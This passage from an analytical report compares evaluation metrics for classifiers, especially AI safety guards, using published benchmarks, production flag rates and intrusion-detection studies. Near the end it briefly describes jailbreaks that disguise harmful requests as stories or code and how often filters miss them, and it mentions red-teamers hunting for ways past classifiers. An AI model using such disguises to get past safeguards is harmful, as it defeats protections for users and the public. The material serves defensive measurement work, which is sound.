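This argument is strong when each flag leads to an action, such as blocking a message or waking an engineer. It is weaker for judges that only estimate how often a model breaks a policy, like those Collot and colleagues studied. For such judges, flagging less at the same J can reduce chance variation in the estimate, so the factor in MCC that Ferrer objects to rewards a real advantage.

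Speech researchers have long used expected cost, including in the speaker verification evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. Ferrer found little use of it elsewhere in machine learning, although *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the total cost of a classifier's errors. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, which is the right measure only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

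### The best threshold as harm becomes rarer

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, also criticise MCC because a classifier whose threshold is chosen to maximise it can detect a smaller share of positives as positives become rarer. In their simulation, positives and negatives come from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions that stay the same as prevalence changes. The classifier with the highest MCC detects 77% of positives when they make up 30% of cases, but only 32% when they make up 1%. On real loan data, a logistic model tuned the same way caught 29% of defaults when they made up 6.7% of cases and 20% when they made up 1.4%.

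Holzmann and Klar regard this as a lack of robustness, because the measure favours classifiers that largely ignore the rare class. Their remedy is to add a constant, d, to the variances in the formula:

modified MCC = J × √[ (d + φ(1 − φ)) / (d + β(1 − β)) ].

A developer can raise ordinary MCC by flagging very few cases, since this makes β(1 − β) small. When d is above zero, the denominator cannot approach zero. The modified measure equals MCC when d is zero and approaches J as d grows. With d at 0.1, the best threshold in the simulation still catches 70% of positives at a prevalence of 1%, but the FPR rises from 0.6% to 7.1%.

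But somebody who always gave misses and false alarms the same relative weight would also flag less as positives became rarer. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to flag a case when its probability of being positive exceeds 1 / (1 + r). This cut-off does not change with prevalence, but fewer cases reach it when positives are rare. At 30% prevalence, the threshold that maximises MCC is a probability of 0.426, which treats a miss as about 1.35 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the same cut-off would catch only 13% of positives, less than half as many as the threshold that maximises MCC at that prevalence.

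The table compares the rules on 100,000 simulated cases, 1,000 of them positive. The figures for the fixed-price and J rules follow from Holzmann and Klar's formulas for the two distributions.

| Rule for setting the threshold | Implied price of a miss | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price implied at 30% prevalence | 1.35 | 13% | 80 | 0.61 |
| Maximise MCC | 5 | 32% | 600 | 0.35 |
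| Maximise modified MCC (d = 0.1) | 39 | 70% | 7,000 | 0.09 |
| Maximise J | 99 | 84% | 15,700 | 0.05 |

Whether missing two thirds of the positives is a fault therefore depends on how many false alarms a miss is worth. If a miss is worth two, the developer who maximises MCC flags too much, and if it is worth 50, too little. The problem with MCC is that its implied number of false alarms per miss changes from 1.35 to 5 for reasons unrelated to the harm.

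The modified measure has the same weakness. With d at 0.1, the classifier that scores best flags any case whose features are more than six times as common among positives as among negatives. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this treats one miss as being as bad as more than 1,600 false alarms. A team that can defend this value of d could state that ratio instead.

### Net benefit and the advice for medical models

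Medical statisticians reach a similar position from the doctor's side. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assess 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk. They want the threshold to come from the medical decision and not from a search for the highest J. If a doctor would operate whenever the probability of cancer is at least t, then

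net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Ferrer shows that net benefit equals the prevalence minus the expected cost, when each miss has a cost of 1.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery for ovarian tumours. In a study of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of them and wrongly flagged 164 women with benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have given 0.43. Compared with that policy, using the model spares 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers, which at this threshold count as much as 180 unnecessary operations. A surgeon cannot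 judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile from the model's accuracy of 0.79 and MCC of 0.63.

Van Calster and colleagues apply two tests to each measure. A measure should be "proper", meaning that replacing correct probabilities with wrong ones cannot improve its expected value. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or take proper account of the costs of errors. In the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures pass both tests and only F1 fails both. J and MCC fail the first test at most thresholds that doctors would use, because the threshold implies relative costs for false positives and false negatives that are not reflected in the measure.

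The ADNEX model had underestimated risk, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, accuracy, J, MCC and similar measures became worse at the 10% threshold, because the correction pushed more women above the threshold and added false positives. Accuracy gives a false positive the same weight as a missed cancer, but surgeons who use a 10% threshold are treating it as one ninth as bad.

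They recommend that every evaluation report four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, plotted over a range of thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease

A report may include sensitivity, specificity and precision as additional description. Van Calster and colleagues also think that researchers worry too much about class imbalance. The rarity of a disease doesn't determine the cost of missing it, because rarity depends on the population and the cost depends on the decision.

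Some of this advice conflicts with reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for setting a minimum specificity in advance, since the tolerable level depends on prevalence and sensitivity. This criticism is fair when a fixed FPR is used as a standard of adequacy, but less so when it is used as a common point for comparing detectors. Their first recommendation, AUROC, works poorly for rare harms, where detectors with an AUROC above 0.9 have missed most attacks at low FPRs. They defend AUROC only as a measure of how well a model ranks cases and accept that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. Filters that output only yes or no cannot produce a calibration plot.

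Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that acting on a model's flags has a higher net benefit than never acting if and only if precision exceeds t. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1, so more than one flag in ten must be right. Axelsson's detector, with a precision of 2%, would still be worth using if a miss were more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

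This calculation assumes that the hundredth false alarm of the day does no more harm than the first. Axelsson worried that operators would stop believing their alarms, and Akinrele and Gowda likewise list lost trust, interrupted work and higher operating costs among the harms of wrongly blocking harmless prompts. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that can be made case by case from those that share a fixed budget. If a team can investigate exactly 100 alarms a day, Flores and colleagues would compare detectors by net benefit among the 100 highest-scoring cases, which ranks the detectors in the same order as precision among those cases.

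### When nobody agrees on the price

The main objection to using expected cost in AI safety is that there is no agreed cost for missing a catastrophic misuse. Ulvila and Gaffney found companies reluctant to disclose their costs even for ordinary intrusions. They suggest that an organisation estimate its own from industry surveys and a careful analysis of its systems, but these sources are little help in estimating the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened.

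Some researchers assume how many false alarms a miss should count as. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting alerts in security operations centres, counts a miss as 10 false alarms and so escalates any alert with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. With that ratio, Filter B's errors in the example with a million cases would be equivalent to 500 false alarms, and Filter A's to 10,099. If a miss counted as 1,000 false alarms, A's total would be about half of B's. A reader who saw only one of these results would not know that the assumed ratio had determined which filter did better.

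The best reply is to show the results over a range of costs. For Filters A and B at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, four rows cover the full range.

| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | Flag nothing |
| 1.7 to 330 | Filter B |
| 330 to 99,000 | Filter A |
| Above 99,000 | Flag everything |

People who set the cost of a miss at 1,000 and at 50,000 disagree by a factor of 50, but both should choose Filter A. Above 99,000, even the 10 cases that A misses cost more than blocking all the harmless ones, so the developer should not offer the service unless a better filter is available. The disagreement affects the choice only when the plausible costs lie on both sides of a value at which the best choice changes. No summary measure can resolve such a disagreement, and choosing by J or MCC only hides whose estimate the choice favors.

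Doctors already work this way. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries would set the risk threshold for advanced ovarian surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a miss counts as much as 19 unnecessary operations, and at 40%, as much as 1.5. Across that whole range, the ADNEX model had a higher net benefit than performing advanced surgery on everyone or on no one, so the clinicians did not have to agree on a threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares two ways of plotting such results. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one, while a cost curve plots the loss against the relative cost of the two errors.

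Developers who need a single number can average over the range. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, equals the average loss when the cost of a false alarm, as a share of the two costs combined, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. This is a poor fit for rare catastrophes, because the cases in which Filter A is the better choice, where a miss costs more than 330 times as much as a false alarm, take up only the lowest 0.3% of that scale and would hardly affect the score. Flores and colleagues therefore derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a range the user considers plausible. The log loss version weights the logarithm of the cost ratio evenly, which suits disagreements that span several orders of magnitude. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* describes the uncertain costs with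 a probability distribution and trains the classifier to minimise the resulting average. Both approaches still require somebody to choose the range or distribution.

Price and prevalence affect Ferrer's normalised cost only through one product, the price of a miss multiplied by φ / (1 − φ). Filter A beats Filter B whenever this product exceeds 0.033, and ranking by J amounts to setting it to 1. When harm is rare, a tenfold uncertainty in prevalence therefore affects the choice as much as a tenfold uncertainty in price, so a single chart can cover both.

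A safety classifier may also look for harms of very different severity, and a single weight cannot suit both insults and instructions for a weapon. Expected cost can weight each type of harm separately, provided the developers measure a separate TPR for each. It can also account for decisions other than allowing or blocking, such as sending a case to a human reviewer. J and MCC, as defined for yes-or-no decisions, cannot represent these.

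## How AI safety classifiers are reported now

None of these proposals has become standard practice for safety classifiers. Public comparisons of guard models tend to lead with F1 or recall, and their test sets contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic does. Developers who run their own chat services sometimes also publish how often their classifiers refuse real users. Artificial Analysis states in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that these models have no common evaluation standard.

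### Average F1 as the headline

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ran its test in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It gave each guard 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, calculated F1 on each dataset, and used the unweighted average as its headline figure.

The first dataset, WildGuardTest, comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) and was built from synthetic prompts that three people labelled. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected the second from real users of a public chatbot demonstration. The third, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain words often found in unsafe requests. The last two columns of the table apply the F1 formula to each dataset's mix of safe and unsafe prompts, first for a rule that flags everything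 and then for a guard with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10.

| Dataset | Prompts | Harmful share | F1, flagging everything | F1, example guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 7% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Unweighted average | | | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The example guard makes errors at the same rates on all three datasets, but its F1 is much lower on ToxicChat because harmful prompts are rarer there. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its F1 would be 0.016. Artificial Analysis weights the datasets equally so that ToxicChat, the largest, does not dominate. This is reasonable if the aim is to cover several kinds of prompt, but it gives two thirds of the weight to datasets in which nearly half the prompts are harmful. If the firm had pooled the prompts instead, about 18% would have been harmful.

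Artificial Analysis chose F1 because a guard can score well only by catching unsafe content without too many false positives. It also publishes recall and specificity, and advises readers to choose a guard based on which error would do more harm in their product. Specificity may matter more for a consumer chat service, and recall for a child-safety tool. Publishing recall and specificity answers much of the criticism of F1, because readers can work out the other measures from them, which they can't do from the average F1.

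F1 also has a practical advantage when labelling is expensive. Lin and colleagues used an automatic filter to set aside prompts that were very likely harmless, and calculated precision, recall and F1 only on the prompts that people had labelled. They expected the omission to make almost no difference. That holds for F1 if the detectors would not have flagged the omitted prompts, because F1 ignores true negatives. But the omission would raise FPR and lower J, because fewer harmless prompts would remain in FPR's denominator.

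An F1 score is hard to judge without knowing what a trivial rule would score. HateBERT, an older detector trained on abusive language, had a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3% on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic. A prompt it flagged was therefore slightly less likely to be toxic than one picked at random, so HateBERT's J was negative. Its F1 of 0.12 does not show this, and is close to the 0.13 that flagging every prompt would score.

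### Recall as the headline

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, rank 14 guards by recall. They argue that missing harmful content is a greater risk than wrongly flagging safe content, and that high precision cannot make up for low recall. Their benchmark has 79,331 items, 54.7% of them harmful.

They report MCC but not J or FPR. Both follow from the column they call ROC-AUC, which equals balanced accuracy because each guard's output was only yes or no. The table shows seven of the guards and what their precision would be if one item in 1,000 were harmful and their error rates stayed the same.

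| Guard | TPR | FPR | F1 | J | MCC | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18% |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25% |
| WildGuard | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.22% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.27% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30% |
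| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34% |

Of the 14 guards, Qwen Guard has the highest recall, but it also flags nearly half of the harmless items. Nemotron Safety has the highest J and MCC and, narrowly, the highest F1. ShieldGemma has the highest precision, both on the benchmark and when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. At that rate, it would still raise about 260 false alarms for each harmful item it caught, and Qwen Guard would raise about 550.

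Recall cannot be the only criterion, because a rule that flags everything has a recall of 1. On this benchmark, that rule would also have a higher F1 (0.71) than eight of the 14 guards. Even if a miss is worse than a false alarm, which guard is better depends on how much worse. On the benchmark's mix of items, Qwen Guard is better than Nemotron Safety if a miss is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, which many people would accept. If one item in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would have to be more than about 2,200 times as bad.

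Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how Harsh and colleagues treat one of its labels. The guard can return "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and they count "controversial" as harmful. They also report its recall and precision with "controversial" counted as safe, and the other measures can be calculated from those two figures.

| "Controversial" counted as | TPR | FPR | F1 | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
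| Harmful | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Safe | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Qwen Guard's recall and F1 are higher when its "controversial" label counts as harmful, while its J and MCC are higher when the label counts as safe. The choice moves it between first and tenth place on recall. Harsh and colleagues think the extra harm caught outweighs the extra false positives. That tradeoff looks favorable on their benchmark, where counting "controversial" as harmful adds about 0.9 false positives for each additional harmful item caught. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it would add about 1,050 for each.

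These calculations depend on FPRs that may not be typical. All the harmless items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that Harsh and colleagues labelled using scores from an automatic toxicity detector. Each item's score averages the toxicity of the prompt and of the text that followed it, but the guards classified only the prompt. Some of their apparent errors could therefore be reasonable classifications of the prompt alone.

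Another comparison gives very different rates for some of the same guards. *Exstill* (2026), a report by a developer that includes tests of the developer's own guards, uses 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. GPT-OSS Safeguard and two versions of Qwen Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. On the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues, GPT-OSS Safeguard flagged 7% and Qwen Guard 46%. The tests may also have used different instructions for the guards and counted "controversial" answers differently.

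The Exstill results also show why harm detection alone is not enough to choose a guard. The developer's larger guard came within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on harm detection, but flagged only 9.8% of harmless items, less than half the other guard's rate. If those rates carried over to a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, the developer's guard would raise at least 9,800 fewer false alarms daily.

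### How the choice of test items changes the scores

The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues combines 67,521 items from RealToxicityPrompts, 47% of them harmful, with 11,810 items from three other datasets, all harmful. Adding the second group raised Qwen Guard's F1 from 0.69 to 0.76, although it could not change the number of false alarms.

Qwen Guard's F1 rose for two reasons. The first is the larger number of harmful items, which would have raised F1 to 0.73 even if Qwen Guard had caught the same share of the added items as of the original ones. The rest of the increase came from the added items being easier to detect. Recall was 80% on RealToxicityPrompts but 95% on BeaverTails, the source of nearly all the additions. J rose from 0.34 to 0.38 only because the added items were easier to detect.

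Harsh and colleagues also varied the toxicity score above which a RealToxicityPrompts item counts as harmful. This changed the labels but not Qwen Guard's answers.

| Toxicity cut-off | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share | 91% | 79% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| F1, flagging everything | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
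| J | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

F1 falls much further than J as the share of harmful items declines. J also falls, because the cut-off determines which borderline items count as harmful and so changes the error rates within each class as well as the share of harmful items. At the two lowest cut-offs, a classifier that flagged everything would have a higher F1 than Qwen Guard. Harsh and colleagues defend a cut-off of 0.5 partly on the grounds that F1 peaks there, but for each of their five best guards F1 is higher at 0.4, though sometimes only slightly. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, that would be a poor reason to choose it, since the peak would partly reflect the share of harmful items.

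J is sensitive to a different choice, the difficulty of the harmless items. Suppose a test set has 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones that look suspicious. A guard catches 80% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The tester then adds 4,500 ordinary harmless prompts, and the guard flags 1% of them.

| | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts only | With ordinary prompts added |
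|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The guard is the same in both columns, but J and MCC rise while F1 falls. A developer could therefore raise J by adding easy harmless items, or raise F1 by adding harmful ones.

Test designers often include difficult harmless prompts for good reason. Rao and colleagues wanted guards to distinguish real threats from questions such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", and a test of ordinary requests would contain few such questions. But the FPR on these prompts is likely to be higher than the rate for ordinary users, so a single FPR for easy and hard prompts combined is hard to interpret. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this problem.

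The labels can also be unreliable. The people who labelled WildGuardTest agreed only moderately on which prompts were harmful (Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an FPR of 4.3% beside F1 for its smaller guard. It also re-examines 1,420 of its guard's apparent failures and reports further results calculated after correcting labels its developers considered wrong.

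Disputed labels are a problem, but correcting labels only where the guard appears to have failed biases the result in its favor. Each correction turns an apparent error into a success, while a wrong label that agrees with the guard still counts as a success. A fairer check would also re-examine a random sample of items on which the guard and the label agreed, ideally with reviewers who did not know the guard's answer.

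### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks. Hu used equal numbers of harmful and harmless items because a model that flags everything would score well on a test made up only of harmful items.

The study mainly contrasts two models that fail in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Their accuracies were not very close, at 0.54 and 0.68, so two other models in the study better illustrate how similar accuracies can hide different errors.

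| | Gemma-2-9B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Harmless items flagged | 27% | 6% |
| Harmful items missed | 8% | 25% |
| J | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| MCC | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Precision at 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Gemma flagged almost five times as many harmless items as gpt-4.1-mini, which missed more than three times as many harmful items as Gemma. J and MCC show this difference no better than accuracy does, because J is a rescaled accuracy when the classes are balanced, and MCC is close to J here. Readers need the false positive and false negative rates to see which mistake each model tends to make.

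Some recent studies report measures of both false positives and false negatives. *TRACE* (2026) tests guards on prompts, a model's written reasoning and its final answers, and gives a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each. Youden's J is one minus the sum of those two rates, so a reader can calculate it and loses no information if the study leaves it out. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gives precision and recall for risky records because accuracy alone can hide missed risks.

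Hu also compares the six open general-purpose models by expected cost, with harmful shares from 1% to 50% and a miss counted as one, five or ten false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest expected cost in most of these combinations, but OLMo does best when harmful items are rare. Expected cost is a better basis for choosing a moderator than balanced accuracy, but the comparison leaves out the option of using no moderator. OLMo does best in five of the 15 combinations, and in all five, flagging nothing would have a lower expected cost.

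For example, if 1% of items are harmful and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, OLMo's errors are as bad as about 151 false alarms per 1,000 items. Using no moderator would miss all ten harmful items, which is as bad as 100 false alarms. OLMo does worse than this because it wrongly flags too many of the other 990 items. The comparison treats a miss as at most ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is low for many of the harms that safety classifiers look for, so it provides little evidence about severe misuse.

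Specialised guards made fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the items it missed were ones it was not designed to catch. A report can make this clear by giving TPR for each type of harm and saying which types the guard covers.

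### Refusal rates on real traffic

Developers with access to real traffic can measure the share of ordinary use that a classifier would block, which benchmarks cannot show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, which screen conversations for help with weapons. The team trained them on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

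An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its J would still have been about 0.56 if it had caught every harmful request. Sharma and colleagues considered that refusal rate impractical and built improved versions. One, covering chemical weapons, blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Another version, with a broader set of forbidden topics, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai.

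Sharma and colleagues looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives below set limits on two public datasets. They did not choose thresholds by J, MCC or F1. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look harmful, the limit was 5 points. Using separate limits for ordinary and suspicious-looking prompts avoids averaging over an arbitrary mixture of the two.

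*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for the successor, measured on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 in a trial that ran alongside the live service. The paper describes this as much lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures come from different classifiers, forbidden topics and periods. They also measure different quantities, since the 0.38% is an increase over the refusals of an unguarded model and the 0.05% is the share of queries that the classifiers flagged.

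The paper's table allows a closer comparison, with its own version of the previous generation's design. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower, not 87% lower. Two intermediate designs refused less than the new system, 0.036% and 0.038%, but did worse when people tried to get around them.

The successor works in two stages. A probe that takes little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The user sees a refusal only if the combined score is high enough, which happens in 0.05% of cases. Anyone comparing published flag rates across systems needs to know whether each rate refers to a first check or to the final decision.

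### Why the flag rate nearly equals the false positive rate

Developers can't directly count how many of these refusals were mistakes, because nobody has labelled every message in production. But when almost all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate (FPR). As with the judges that Collot and colleagues studied, the flag rate equals FPR + J × φ, where φ is the prevalence of harmful messages, so the two rates differ by at most φ. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and J is 0.95, the gap is slightly less than 0.01 percentage points. That is a small part of a flag rate of 0.38%, but about a fifth of a rate of 0.05%. The approximation becomes less accurate as a classifier improves, because true detections make up a larger share of its flags.

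A fall in the flag rate from 0.38% to 0.05% matters a great deal to users, but it hardly affects J. The table compares two invented classifiers with these flag rates on a million messages, where each catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones.

| Flag rate | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 3,800 | 500 |
| False alarms | 3,705 | 405 |
| Precision | 2.5% | 19% |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| MCC | 0.15 | 0.42 |
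| J | 0.946 | 0.950 |

The second classifier wrongly refuses 3,300 fewer messages, yet J rises by only 0.003. A drop in TPR from 0.950 to 0.947 would cancel that rise. F1, MCC and precision all show the improvement clearly, but their values depend on the assumed prevalence of 1 in 10,000, which cannot be worked out from the flag rate alone. The flag rate is a simpler way to communicate the effect on users than any of these metrics.

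Readers need more than a low flag rate to judge a classifier, since one that flags nothing has a flag rate of zero. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also asked people to find ways past their classifiers. They report 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts for the earlier design and 0.005 for the new one. The second figure is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

This counts successful strategies, not the share of harmful messages that got through, so it is not a TPR. It also depends on the testers' skill and persistence. It may be more informative than a TPR from a fixed test set when attackers adapt to the classifier, but it cannot be combined with the flag rate to give J, MCC or expected cost.

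Anthropic researchers also use a summary designed for low false positive rates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compare classifiers that use less compute by calculating the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0.001 to 0.1, with FPR on a logarithmic scale like the one Carlini and colleagues recommend. They considered AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and found TPR at one FPR too noisy.

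The lower end of that scale is twice the successor's flag rate of 0.05%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the harmless test data include OR-Bench, and the researchers expected much higher false positive rates on these data than for typical users. A classifier with an FPR of 1% on that test set could refuse far fewer than 1% of real conversations. The score is useful for ranking classifiers on the same data, but readers cannot use it to work out how many users a classifier would refuse.

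## Whether error rates measured on a benchmark hold in deployment

The calculations so far that apply test-set results to deployment change only the prevalence and assume that TPR and FPR stay as measured. Precision, MCC and expected cost at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 all rely on this assumption. J does not depend on prevalence, but it is calculated from the same two rates. If those rates differ in deployment, all of these figures are wrong, including J.

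### What has to stay the same

Write x for an input and y for its true class. The usual form of the assumption is that, for both classes,

P(x | y) in the test set = P(x | y) in deployment.

A classifier with a fixed threshold has the same TPR and FPR in deployment as on the test set if the harmful inputs are of the same kinds and in the same proportions, and the same is true of the harmless inputs. Only the prevalence may change. The rates could also stay the same by luck when the inputs change, but nobody can count on that.

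The assumption matters because TPR is itself an average. If a share w₁ of harmful inputs are of type 1, a share w₂ of type 2 and so on, then

TPR = w₁ × TPR₁ + w₂ × TPR₂ + …

FPR is a similar average over types of harmless input. J therefore depends on the mix of inputs within each class.

Suppose half the harmful inputs in deployment are of a new kind, and Filter A catches only 30% of them. It still catches 90% of the rest, so its TPR is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. Suppose also that the harmless inputs are less familiar and its FPR doubles. Prevalence stays at 0.1%.

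| Filter A | Expected from the test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| J | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MCC | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Precision | 0.083 | 0.029 |

J falls by about a third, MCC by half and precision by two thirds, and no correction for prevalence could have predicted these drops. The change can also reverse a ranking. Filter B has a J of 0.60, so if its own error rates held, it would now beat Filter A on J, the one measure that had favoured A at every prevalence.

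### Evidence from intrusion detection

Several of the worked examples above use data from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran with artificial network traffic. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), argues that neither error rate from that evaluation can be trusted to hold elsewhere.

The FPR depends on the harmless traffic a detector is tested on. Lincoln Laboratory described its artificial traffic as similar to that of Air Force bases, but McHugh found no published evidence that detectors would raise false alarms on it as often as on real traffic. Real networks carry many odd but innocent packets, often because of badly written software, and some look just like attacks. As far as McHugh could tell, the laboratory had not considered including such packets.

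The TPR depends on the mix of attacks. The DARPA evaluation had 64 probes, in which an intruder explores a network, and 247 attacks of three other kinds, although probes were by far the most common kind in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of probes and 40% of everything else. It would catch 50% of the attacks in the DARPA mix but 85% if nine in ten attacks were probes, even though it would still miss most of the other attacks. McHugh thinks an overall detection rate from the DARPA mix is very unlikely to match performance in the field.

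Labelling errors may also make the measured rates wrong even for the test traffic. In CICIDS2017, for example, empty connections are labelled as web attacks, and a detector's ability to recognise them may be useless against an attack that sends data.

The malware tests by Arp and colleagues come close to a controlled experiment because they changed the source of the malware but kept the numbers of malicious and harmless apps the same, with malware making up one in eleven apps. The published accuracy and F1 imply that one detector's TPR fell from about 0.88 to 0.74 and its FPR rose from about 0.019 to 0.031, so its J fell from 0.86 to 0.71.

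Cárdenas and colleagues tested the effect of choosing a threshold in one period and using it in another. They built a simple detector for buffer overflows, attacks that give a program more data than it has set aside memory for. The detector raised an alarm whenever a program started with an unusually long input. They chose the threshold on two weeks of the DARPA data and then applied it to the three weeks before, treating a miss as 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. They do not give the last row of the table, but it follows from their costs and attack rates.

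| | Weeks used to choose the threshold | Weeks of "operation" |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per 100,000 program starts | 16 | 7 |
| Expected cost with the detector | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Expected cost of flagging nothing | 0.136 | 0.060 |

The cost more than doubled in the second period, even though attacks were less than half as common, and the operator would have done better to switch the detector off. Cárdenas and colleagues explain that some ordinary programs ran with long inputs in those weeks and that a larger share of attacks stayed below the threshold. Both periods came from the same artificial network, so moving to a real one would probably be a bigger change.

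### Plain and disguised requests to chatbots

Safety classifiers face a similar problem with jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, for example as a story or in code. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, introduced a benchmark called BELLS to test filters on both plain and disguised requests. LLM Guard, an open-source filter, caught 79.9% of the disguised harmful requests but only 0.2% of the plain ones. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 54.5% and 4.9%. GPT-4, which simply had to answer whether each prompt was harmful, caught about 87% of both. (The paper's main table has the two column headings the wrong way round, as its results for each type of harm make clear.)

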